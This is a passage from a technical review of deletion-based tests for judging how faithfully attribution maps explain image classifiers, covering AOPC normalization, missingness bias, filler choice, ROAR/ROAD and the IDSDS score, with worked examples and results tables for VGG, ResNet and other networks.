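| 4 | $x_3$ (0.1) | 1.0 | $x_1$ (0) | 1.0 |
| AOPC | | 3.0/4 = 0.75 | | 3.6/4 = 0.90 |

In the opposite order, the falls are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for the first model, an average of 0.50, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for the second, an average of 0.35. Both maps are perfect, and the second model scores better in both orders only because most of its output comes from one input.

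Even a bad map of the second model can score better than the perfect map of the first. Suppose a map correctly puts $x_3$ first but ranks the other three inputs in reverse order. The falls are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and the score is 0.80. Dividing each score by the total fall would not fix this, because the total fall is 1 for both models.

The way a model combines its inputs matters too. Edin and colleagues give two further models. One outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. The other requires both members of each pair. An image classifier resembles the first model if either of two flowers is enough to identify the plant, and the second if it needs to see both a wheel and a handlebar. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering can reach:

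| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, evidence spread out ($f_1$) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, evidence concentrated ($f_2$) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either member of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both members of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible map of the last model scores higher than the best possible map of the third.

### Rescaling by the best and worst orderings

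The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to place each score between these two limits, which they compute separately for every model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The perfect maps of the two linear models now both score 1:

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75 - 0.50} = 1, \qquad \frac{0.90 - 0.35}{0.90 - 0.35} = 1$$

The second model's bad map drops to $(0.80 - 0.35)/0.55 = 0.82$. In the least-relevant-first order, a perfect map scores 0. Implementations should follow the paper's algorithm, which subtracts the lower limit as above. The formula in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, so a perfect map would score 0 and the worst possible map −1.

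Rescaling could reverse the published comparisons between image classifiers. After canonization, for example, LRP-ε+ had an AOPC of 0.39 on VGG-16 and 0.30 on ResNet-18. Nobody has published the lower and upper AOPC limits for these networks. If the limits were 0.10 and 0.60 for VGG-16 and 0.10 and 0.35 for ResNet-18, ResNet-18 would score higher after normalization, with 0.80 against 0.58 for VGG-16.

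Edin and colleagues tested the method on twelve language models, built on four architectures and trained on five text datasets, with eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, where they could search every ordering, the average upper limit on AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

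They then compared the rankings before and after normalization on longer texts. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means that the order did not change and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated:

| Dataset | Models, most relevant first | Methods, most relevant first | Models, least relevant first | Methods, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
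| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was SNLI with the least relevant words deleted first, where the order of the models did not change.

The methods' order is stable partly because of the formula itself. Normalization rescales the scores of all methods for a given model and input in the same way, so it cannot change their order on a single input. It can change their order only in the average over inputs. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.10 on an image whose limits are 0.20 apart and loses by 0.15 on one whose limits are 0.60 apart. B has the better raw average, but after normalization A wins by 0.50 on the first image and loses by 0.25 on the second,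 so A has the better average.

Even after normalization, the best attribution method on the Yelp reviews scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates assumptions that most attribution methods share, such as the independence of inputs, but they did not test this.

### Finding the limits for image patches

The definition allows normalization for images as well as text. The researcher has to divide each image into patches, choose a filler and find the best and worst orderings for each network and image.

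An exact search sounds hopeless, because 16 patches have about 21 trillion orderings. But the output depends only on which patches are missing, not on the order in which they disappeared. A 4×4 grid has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible sets of missing patches, so that many runs of the network provide everything the search needs. Let $D(S)$ be the fall in output when the set $S$ is missing. The highest total over all orderings that remove $S$ is then

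$$U(S) = D(S) + \max_{i \in S}\, U\big(S \setminus \{i\}\big), \qquad U(\varnothing) = 0$$

The software works up from the smallest sets to the full grid, then divides the result by 16 to get the upper limit. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower limit. At 1,000 images per second, this takes about a minute per image, or nine hours for 500 images on one network. The same limits apply to every attribution method, as long as the filler stays the same.

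Patches in a 4×4 grid are 56 pixels wide, which is coarse even for Grad-CAM. The 14×14 grid of 16-pixel patches has 196 patches and far too many subsets for an exact search. Edin and colleagues use beam search for such cases. It keeps the $B$ best partial orderings at each step and extends each by every remaining patch, which takes about $BN^2$ runs. With $B = 5$, that is 1,280 runs for 16 patches and about 192,000 for 196, compared with 16 and 196 runs for a plain AOPC.

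A narrow beam can miss the best ordering. For example, suppose a model outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ is present. A beam of one removes $x_3$ first, because it is the only single input whose removal has any effect. The total falls in output after each removal are 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.53. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ first gives 0, 0.7 and 1.0, a higher average of 0.57. Neighbouring patches in a photograph often show parts of the same object and can substitute for one another, so searches on images may need wide beams.

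A beam width of five was enough for most of the text datasets, but the AG-News models needed 1,000. With 196 patches, a width of 1,000 would require about 38 million runs, or 11 hours per image at the same speed. A researcher can check the beam width on a 4×4 grid, where the exact limits are available, and double it on the finer grid until the limits stop changing. If the search misses the best ordering, the upper limit is too low and the normalized scores are too high, and any score above 1 means the search missed it.

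An exact search for the best ordering is infeasible with individual pixels. Møller and colleagues treat finding that ordering as an optimization problem, but evaluating even one ordering of a 224×224 image at every step takes 50,176 model runs. They instead estimate the area under the curve from a random sample of steps. If the curve stays between 0 and 1, their error bound implies that about 185 steps are enough to be within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability. Sampling reduces the computation needed to score a given ordering, but it doesn't find the best one. For that, they train a second network to produce maps that score well, though the score of such a map is only a lower bound on the highest achievable score.

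### Confidence and calibration

Normalization corrects for differences in how networks use evidence, but it works less well for differences in calibration, meaning how closely a network's probabilities match how often it is right. Hesse and colleagues point out that changing calibration alone can change a deletion score.

Doubling every class score, for example, leaves the predicted labels the same. An AOPC computed before the softmax doubles, and so do its limits, so the normalized score does not change. After the softmax, rescaling by the limits need not cancel the difference, because the softmax changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's score leads by 4 on the full image, by 1 after the first removal and by 0 after the second. Its probability goes from 0.98 to 0.73 to 0.50, which gives an AOPC of 0.37. With doubled scores,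 the probability goes from 1.00 to 0.88 to 0.50, and the AOPC is 0.31.

A model's confidence also limits its AOPC. Probability cannot fall below zero, so the average drop that AOPC measures cannot exceed the model's probability on the full image. The adversarially trained ResNet-50, for example, had an average confidence of 0.56, so even perfect maps could not give it an average AOPC above 0.56 on the same images.

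### How networks react to missing regions

A blank patch removes information, but it also creates a kind of image unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new ResNet-50s trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, so at least 63 of the 76 points were lost because the first network had not been trained on such images.

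In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that the resulting errors are systematic, a distortion they call missingness bias. As they blacked out 16×16-pixel patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions had little to do with the original class.

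A small vision transformer was much less affected. Transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the software can leave a patch out instead of painting it black. Even with black patches, the transformer kept its predictions better than ResNet-50 did. Black patches can still change a transformer's prediction, however. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer stops classifying as a tumour when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour remains visible.

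Jain and colleagues got similar results with ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and a VGG-16 with batch normalization. They compared each network with a transformer and included no DenseNet, so their experiments do not show which of the three families reacts most strongly. The earlier test by Hesse and colleagues, which deletes the most damaging patch from each image, gives a partial answer:

| Network | Accuracy, intact images | Accuracy, one patch deleted | Share retained |
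|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 36.39% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 41.94% | 55% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32% | 46.91% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 81.43% | 57.92% | 71% |

The last column is a new calculation from their figures. Some of the loss is real, because the deleted patch may contain the object, but VGG-16 loses more than ResNet-50 even with no attribution map involved. A steeper early fall tends to raise AOPC in the most-relevant-first order, so VGG-16 may start with an advantage unrelated to its maps.

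Missingness bias can also make a deletion test useless on one network and informative on another. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of LIME maps on ResNet-50: its own, those of a second ResNet-50 trained with another seed, those of the transformer, and random ones. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four. On the transformer, its own maps clearly did best. When they retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its own maps did best there too, so LIME's usefulness is not limited to transformers.

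Normalization does not solve this problem, because the search for the limits uses the same damaged images. If blanking one corner makes a network classify the image as a crossword puzzle, the best ordering will remove that corner early, whatever it contained.

Researchers can measure the bias before they compare networks. The standard measure, which Sridhar and colleagues use, compares how often the network predicts each class on damaged images, $q_c$, with how often it does so on intact ones, $p_c$:

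$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network predicts two classes equally often on intact images but in a ratio of 9 to 1 on damaged ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.37$. A value of 0 means the class frequencies did not change, although individual predictions may have. Reporting this figure for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet at several deletion levels would show whether the test itself affects the three networks similarly.

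Sridhar and colleagues also reduce the bias by fitting one linear layer to the outputs of the trained network, so that its prediction for a damaged image matches its prediction for the intact one. This takes much less computation than retraining. Their image experiments used a transformer on medical scans, so the correction still needs testing on convolutional networks with 1,000 classes. With that many classes, the full linear layer would have about a million weights, and they recommend a smaller version when there are many classes.

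### The choice of filler

The filler can change which deletion order is best, even for a linear model. Replacing input $x_i$ with the filler value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c)$. Suppose two inputs have values of 2 and 1 and weights of 2 and 3. If the filler is the mean colour, which is 0 after preprocessing, removing each input lowers the output by 4 and 3 respectively, so the first input should be removed first. If the filler is black, which is about −2 after PyTorch's preprocessing, the output falls by about 8 and 9, so the second input should be removed first.

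In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of filler affects deletion scores on a ResNet-50, using over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet images. Their 11 fillers included single colours, added noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some frequencies. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly from one filler to another, and rankings on a transformer were just as unstable. A researcher could therefore choose a filler that favours a particular method, and a comparison made with one filler may not hold with another.

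They also offer a proof for linear models, half of which needs correcting. When inputs are replaced with zero, the best order ranks them by $w_i x_i$, as Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion do. When noise between 0 and 1 is added instead, they conclude that the best order ranks inputs by $w_i$, as the plain gradient does. But this noise raises an input by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by $+0.5\,w_i$. To keep the output low, inputs with the smallest weights should be changed first, so the gradient's order is the worst. The broader conclusion that the best order depends on the filler still holds.

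Insertion rankings were more stable on ResNet-50, but the reason makes that stability questionable. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still far from anything in the training data, so the score mostly rewarded maps that quickly made the image look normal. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which earlier work had proposed as a more consistent measure, did not remove the dependence on the filler.

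No filler is neutral for every network. Picard and colleagues found that ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for most images made of filler alone. They then searched for an image that drives the activations before the classifier to zero, and the images they found differed widely between networks. In a comparison of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, a shared filler may therefore remove more evidence from one network than from another, but with a separate filler for each, the networks no longer receive the same damaged images. Running the comparison with several shared fillers is more practical, and a ranking of methods that holds for all of them deserves more trust.

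### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues developed remove and retrain (ROAR) so that models would be tested on the same kind of altered images they were trained on. For each attribution method, they computed maps for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trained five ResNet-50s from scratch on each altered dataset. A method scores better if accuracy falls with fewer pixels replaced.

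This takes a lot of compute. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods at five levels, with five runs each, which meant training 450 networks per dataset. Repeating this for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet would take 1,350 networks per dataset.

A more basic objection is that the maps explain the original network, but the scores come from retrained ones. Suppose a classifier identifies a bird by its beak, although the background would have worked equally well. A faithful map marks the beak. When the beak is removed, a new network learns to use the background, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can delay the fall in accuracy and that the evaluated model differs from the explained one.

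Each attribution method also produces its own altered training set, and therefore its own new networks. As Hesse and colleagues argue, this prevents a fair comparison, because the difference between two methods includes the difference between the networks trained for them. Comparing architectures adds another problem, because if DenseNet learns better than VGG from images with deleted pixels, its accuracy will fall more slowly and its maps will seem worse.

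### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the deleted regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the software blanks out the left side for one class and the right side for the other. A retrained network can infer the class from which side is blank, so accuracy does not fall and the good map gets the worst possible score.

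They express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask. The harder the mask is to recover from the altered image, the more the third term cancels the second. With a fixed colour the mask is easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the second. In the left-or-right example, the mask contains the full one bit of information about the class.

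The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Leakage may also help explain a surprising result from ROAR, in which the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random pixels, and often worse. A random mask cannot reveal the class, so leakage could not keep accuracy up for the random baseline.

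Remove and debias (ROAD) hides the mask of removed pixels instead of retraining the model. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of $\tfrac{1}{6}$ for the four direct neighbours and $\tfrac{1}{12}$ for the four diagonal neighbours, then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings of explanation methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 with this filler, compared with 0.15 with a fixed colour. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

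ROAD is a sensible choice for ranking methods on one network, but its scores are not comparable between networks because they still depend on how each network uses its evidence and reacts to the smoothed areas. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. This bias matters for Grad-CAM because its enlarged maps are blurrier for ResNet and DenseNet than for VGG's last convolution.

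Both the leak and the need to train a new network for each method arise because the attribution map determines which pixels are missing during training. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) avoids both problems by fine-tuning each network once, on images with randomly placed blank patches.

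## A deletion test built for comparing models

IDSDS measures how well an attribution map predicts the effect of deleting each image patch individually. Hesse and colleagues designed it to compare networks as well as explanation methods. Because only one patch is missing at a time, a short round of extra training can prepare the network for every image in the test. The score depends only on the order of the effects, so a network with larger outputs gains no advantage.

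### The score step by step

For each image, the software does the following:

1. Divide the image into 16 patches in a 4×4 grid. In a 224×224 image, each patch is 56 pixels wide.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record the true class's score before the softmax.
3. Replace one patch with zeros (the mean colour after preprocessing), run the network again and record how far the class score drops. Repeat this for each of the other patches, with the rest of the image intact.
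4. Compute the attribution map for the intact image and add up the attributions in each patch.
5. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops.

The final score is the average correlation over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_m(x_n)\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $A_m(x_n)$ is the sum of the attributions in patch $m$ of image $x_n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch, and the angle brackets mean the list over all 16 patches. The correlation $r$ ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

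Suppose an image has four patches and a class score of 10 when intact:

| Patch | Score without it | Drop | Attribution sum | Rank by drop | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 11 | −1 | −0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The map puts B and C in the wrong order. With $P$ patches, no ties and rank differences $d_m$, the correlation is

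$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{P(P^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Doubling every class score changes the drops to 8, 2, 4 and −2, but their order and the 0.8 stay the same. Any increasing transformation of the class score also leaves both unchanged, because all the drops in an image start from the same intact score.

As with the maps, adding the same quantity to every class score can change the test's result without changing any probability. Suppose deleting patch A lowers the true class's score by 2 and deleting patch B lowers it by 1. If a second network is identical except that it lowers every class score by a further 2 when B is missing, its drops are 2 and 3, so B ranks above A. Subtracting the average of all class scores fixes this too, provided it is done in both the map and the drops.

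### Fine-tuning with one patch missing

Selvaraju and colleagues had already correlated Grad-CAM maps with the effects of covering parts of an image. IDSDS adds a step that prepares the network for such images. Hesse and colleagues start from pretrained weights and train for 30 more passes through ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images. Each patch is therefore missing from 1 image in 32, so intact images outnumber images without that patch by 16 to 1. The test has the same proportions, because it uses the intact image in 16 comparisons and each damaged version in one.

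The positions of the blank patches cannot reveal the class. The information that a mask $M$ carries about the class $C$ is

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about which patch is missing and $H(M \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. The software picks the patch without looking at the class, so the two are equal and the difference is zero. One fine-tuned network then serves every attribution method, and the fine-tuning took about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

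To handle unfamiliar images, *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the network, while *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the deleted regions with plausible content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The risk is that the generator may repaint a deleted ear, for example, and so restore the evidence that the deletion removed.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so Hesse and colleagues checked what happened to its accuracy, both on intact images and after deleting the most damaging patch from each image:

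| Network | Accuracy on intact images, before → after | Accuracy with one patch deleted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% → 72.07% | 36.39% → 46.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% → 76.92% | 41.94% → 53.97% |
| ResNet-50 without normalization | 75.81% → 75.14% | 42.50% → 49.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% → 82.74% | 57.92% → 64.55% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88% → 75.81% | 34.13% → 38.26% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% → 68.37% | 47.36% → 55.21% |

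Fine-tuning barely changes most networks' accuracy on intact images. The exception is BagNet-33, which classifies from small windows of the image. It gains four points, so the tested model differs noticeably from the published one. On damaged images, ResNet-50 gains 12 points and the B-cos version only 4. Either the B-cos network depends more on single patches or the fine-tuning prepared it less well, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

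They also compared the networks' behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The probability of the true class changed by 0.049 on average for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed from each other by 0.133. For Grad-CAM maps, the corresponding differences were 0.047, 0.039 and 0.193. After fine-tuning, randomly selected channels in the last convolutional layer still responded most strongly to much the same images. The fine-tuned networks are therefore close to the originals but not interchangeable with them, since the change in true-class probability for ResNet-50 was more than a third of the difference between the two original networks.

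The ranking of methods on ResNet-50 was stable when the researchers changed the test's settings. The correlation was 0.93 between the rankings with 4 and 16 patches, and 0.90 between those with 16 and 64. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful. Each patch was then 28 pixels wide, smaller than one cell of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map. Scores fall as the number of patches rises, so a comparison between networks has to use the same number for each.

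Replacing the zeros with random noise gave a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the original, and a heavy blur gave 0.96. Picard and colleagues had found much larger changes with sequential deletion, but they tried 11 fillers on an unchanged network, whereas Hesse and colleagues tried three and fine-tuned the network for each. Changing the fine-tuning seed also made almost no difference. All these checks tested the order of methods on one architecture, so they do not show that the order of networks is equally stable.

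### Scores on ResNet-50

The table shows selected results for ResNet-50, including scores for the same test without fine-tuning and for maps converted to absolute values:

| Method | Without fine-tuning | IDSDS | IDSDS, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.111 |
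| Layer-CAM | 0.302 | 0.192 | – |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 | – |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.183 | – | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.103 |

The uniform baseline is an image of random values drawn from a uniform distribution, not a single colour. It beats the zero baseline, which is surprising because the test replaces patches with zeros.

Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM leads Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline by 0.081, but with fine-tuning it trails by 0.019. The two versions of the test rank the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, but a different method comes first in each. The ranking helps in choosing between methods as people normally run them, but it does not compare them at the same layer, which gives Grad-CAM the easier task.

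Even the best of these scores is low. For a random order of 16 patches, the correlation on a single image has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a correlation of 0.25 on one image could easily be chance. Averaging over 50,000 images reduces this noise to roughly 0.001, which is enough to measure small differences between methods, but it doesn't make any individual map reliable.

Taking absolute values halves the score of the best method but raises that of Input×Gradient. In sequential deletion, all the gradient-based maps score better with absolute values. But when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after each deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients became the best methods in that test too. They suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image is close to the image being explained, and that the size matters more when much of the image is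 gone. SmoothGrad lowered the score of every signed method they combined it with, for example from 0.196 to 0.049 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

The built-in explanations of two other networks did better, with the B-cos ResNet-50 reaching 0.314 and BagNet-33 reaching 0.797. Each score again applies to the network and method together.

### Differences between networks

Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and higher on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues show these results only in plots, but a later study provides numbers. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, reran the test on the ImageNet validation images that each network classifies correctly. The ResNet-50 scores for Integrated Gradients came within 0.003 of the original ones:

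| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.494 | 0.252 | 0.137 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
| Size of each patch's drop, without its sign | 0.673 | 0.378 | 0.062 |

With either baseline, Integrated Gradients scores about twice as high on VGG-16 as on ResNet-50. The narrower comparisons by Hesse and colleagues reveal more about possible causes:

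| Change to the network | Effect on IDSDS | Repeated on VGG |
|---|---|---|
| More layers (ResNet-18, 50, 101, 152) | Falls | Yes, same result |
| Wider layers (ResNet-50) | Falls for most methods | No |
| No batch normalization (ResNet-50) | Rises for all methods | Yes, rises for almost all |
| No normalization or bias terms (ResNet-50) | Rises further for almost all methods | Yes, rises for almost all |

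The result for normalization is the most informative, because removing it hardly changes ResNet-50's accuracy. It is unclear whether normalization harms the maps directly or whether removing it helps because that also removes the learned shifts, which act as bias terms.

More accurate networks generally had lower scores, which Hesse and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The drop in score depends on how a network gains its accuracy, since adding depth lowered IDSDS more than adding width did. Grad-CAM and its close variant XGrad-CAM tended to be the best methods on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline tended to be best on those with low scores. The researchers suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, while a complex one requires a method that covers every layer.

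IDSDS also produced the finding that attributions computed before the softmax do better than those computed after it. The test favours this result by design, because it measures drops in the class score before the softmax. A neutral comparison would also score attributions computed from the probability against drops in that probability.

Neither study tested a DenseNet, and the trends above do not predict where one would rank. DenseNet-121 has more layers than ResNet-50, which might lower its score, but far fewer trained weights. It also normalizes before almost every convolution, which the VGG and ResNet experiments do not cover. Adding DenseNet-121 to the comparison would take 30 passes of fine-tuning and 17 network runs per image, or 850,000 runs for the validation set. A study that includes LRP should fine-tune DenseNet before canonizing it, because fine-tuning changes the normalization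 constants that canonization merges into other layers.

### How far the scores are comparable

IDSDS has one clear advantage over AOPC for comparing networks, because a perfect score is always possible. Occlusion, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines it, computes exactly the drops that IDSDS measures when both use the same 16 patches and the same filler. Occlusion would therefore score 1 on any network, as long as no drops are tied or ties are handled identically in both lists of drops.

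The same fact makes the test unsuitable for ranking occlusion against other methods. The test also favours methods that run the network on similar deletions. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that runs the network on many partly masked copies of the image, averaged 0.447 over Lei You's three networks, against 0.295 for Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline. On FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images with removable parts, the test painted over parts or replaced them with background texture, and KernelSHAP scored 0.299, slightly below RISE at 0.302. The images also differed, so the type of deletion may not explain the whole difference. Lei You sets KernelSHAP apart because of its advantage on ImageNet, but DECAF, the method the study introduces, also builds its ImageNet explanations from the deletions used in the test.

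A larger difficulty for comparing networks is that single deletions miss redundant evidence. Suppose patches A and B each show a flower, and either flower adds 6 to the class score. A leaf in patch C adds 1, and patch D adds nothing. Dividing the credit equally between the flowers gives a sensible map:

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
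| Drop if either flower is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Drop if both flowers are necessary | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, deleting one flower has no effect because the other remains. Deleting the leaf then has the largest effect, although the flowers supply 6 of the 7 points, and the map gets a negative score. The same map gets a perfect score if the network needs both flowers. A network can therefore have a low IDSDS because it has several sources of the same evidence, even if its explanations are good.

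BagNet-33 computes class evidence separately for each window of 33×33 pixels and averages the results, so deleting a patch affects only the windows that overlap it. Its built-in map shows the evidence from each window, and adding up that evidence within a patch nearly gives the drop from deleting the patch. The match is not exact, because windows cross patch borders and a blank area can count for or against a class. Much of BagNet's score of 0.797 therefore follows from how it combines evidence. This is an advantage for someone who wants an explanation in terms of separate patches, but it does not show that the same kind of map would work as well on a ResNet.

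Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions treat each patch as independent, which real networks do not. They reply that every explanation has to simplify, because the only exact one is the network itself, which is too complex to understand. They add that other deletion tests make similar assumptions and that no single degree of simplification is correct. This is a good defence for ranking methods on one network, where every method faces the same simplification. It is weaker for ranking networks, because the simplification may be much more accurate for one network than for another.

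Networks also differ in how often deleting a patch raises the class score. The last row of Lei You's results shows this, because it ranks patches by the absolute values of the exact drops used in the test. If every deletion lowered the class score, that row would contain only ones. The 0.062 for ViT-B/16 suggests that increases and decreases are nearly balanced there, while the 0.673 for VGG-16 suggests that decreases dominate. Methods without negative values, such as RISE and Grad-CAM with its outer ReLU, are therefore at a greater disadvantage on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. This cannot fully explain VGG-16's lead, since Integrated Gradients keeps the signs and also shows a large gap. The balance is not a fixed property of the transformer either, since the unsigned drops scored 0.983 on ViT-B/16 when Lei You deleted whole bird parts in FunnyBirds.

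Scores also depend on how widely the evidence is spread across patches. Spearman correlation gives the order of two unimportant patches as much weight as the order of the two most important ones. If three of 16 patches contain nearly all the evidence, a map that ranks those three correctly and the other 13 at random has an expected score of only 0.46. A good method can score higher on a network that uses more of the image, because fewer patches are nearly tied in importance.

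Researchers who use IDSDS to compare VGG, ResNet and DenseNet can measure these differences directly. The runs that the test already requires give the share of deletions that raise the class score and the spread of the 16 drops. Checking for redundancy requires extra runs with two patches deleted. If the patches contribute additively, deleting both lowers the class score by the sum of their separate drops. If they are redundant, as the two flowers are, the joint drop is larger than that sum. A 4×4 grid has 120 pairs, so testing a random sample of images would keep the number of runs manageable. The fine-tuning would also have to include images with two blank patches.

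Published IDSDS results still cover few architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods on eight networks but measures faithfulness with other metrics. It finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, whereas Hesse and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

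## Whether a ranking of methods carries over to another architecture

Published comparisons of attribution methods usually use a ResNet-50, so someone who wants to explain a DenseNet-121 needs to know whether the ranking carries over. Studies disagree on this. Hesse and colleagues describe the order of methods under IDSDS as fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but in the Meta-Rank benchmark, networks agreed strongly in only 2 of 18 comparisons.

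### Eight methods in 26 test cases

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues built Meta-Rank from eight methods: the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. Deconvolution resembles Guided Backpropagation but ignores which ReLUs were active. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by an enlarged Grad-CAM map.

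To rank the methods, they deleted a growing share of each image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They did this twice for every network and dataset, once with the most relevant pixels first and once with the least relevant first. Each combination of network, dataset and deletion order is one test case:

| Network | Datasets | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Satellite images, food, ImageNet, scenes | 8 |
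| VGG-19 | Satellite images, food, ImageNet | 6 |
| Inception-v4 | Satellite images, food, ImageNet | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | Scenes | 2 |
| DenseNet-121 | Satellite images | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Satellite images | 2 |

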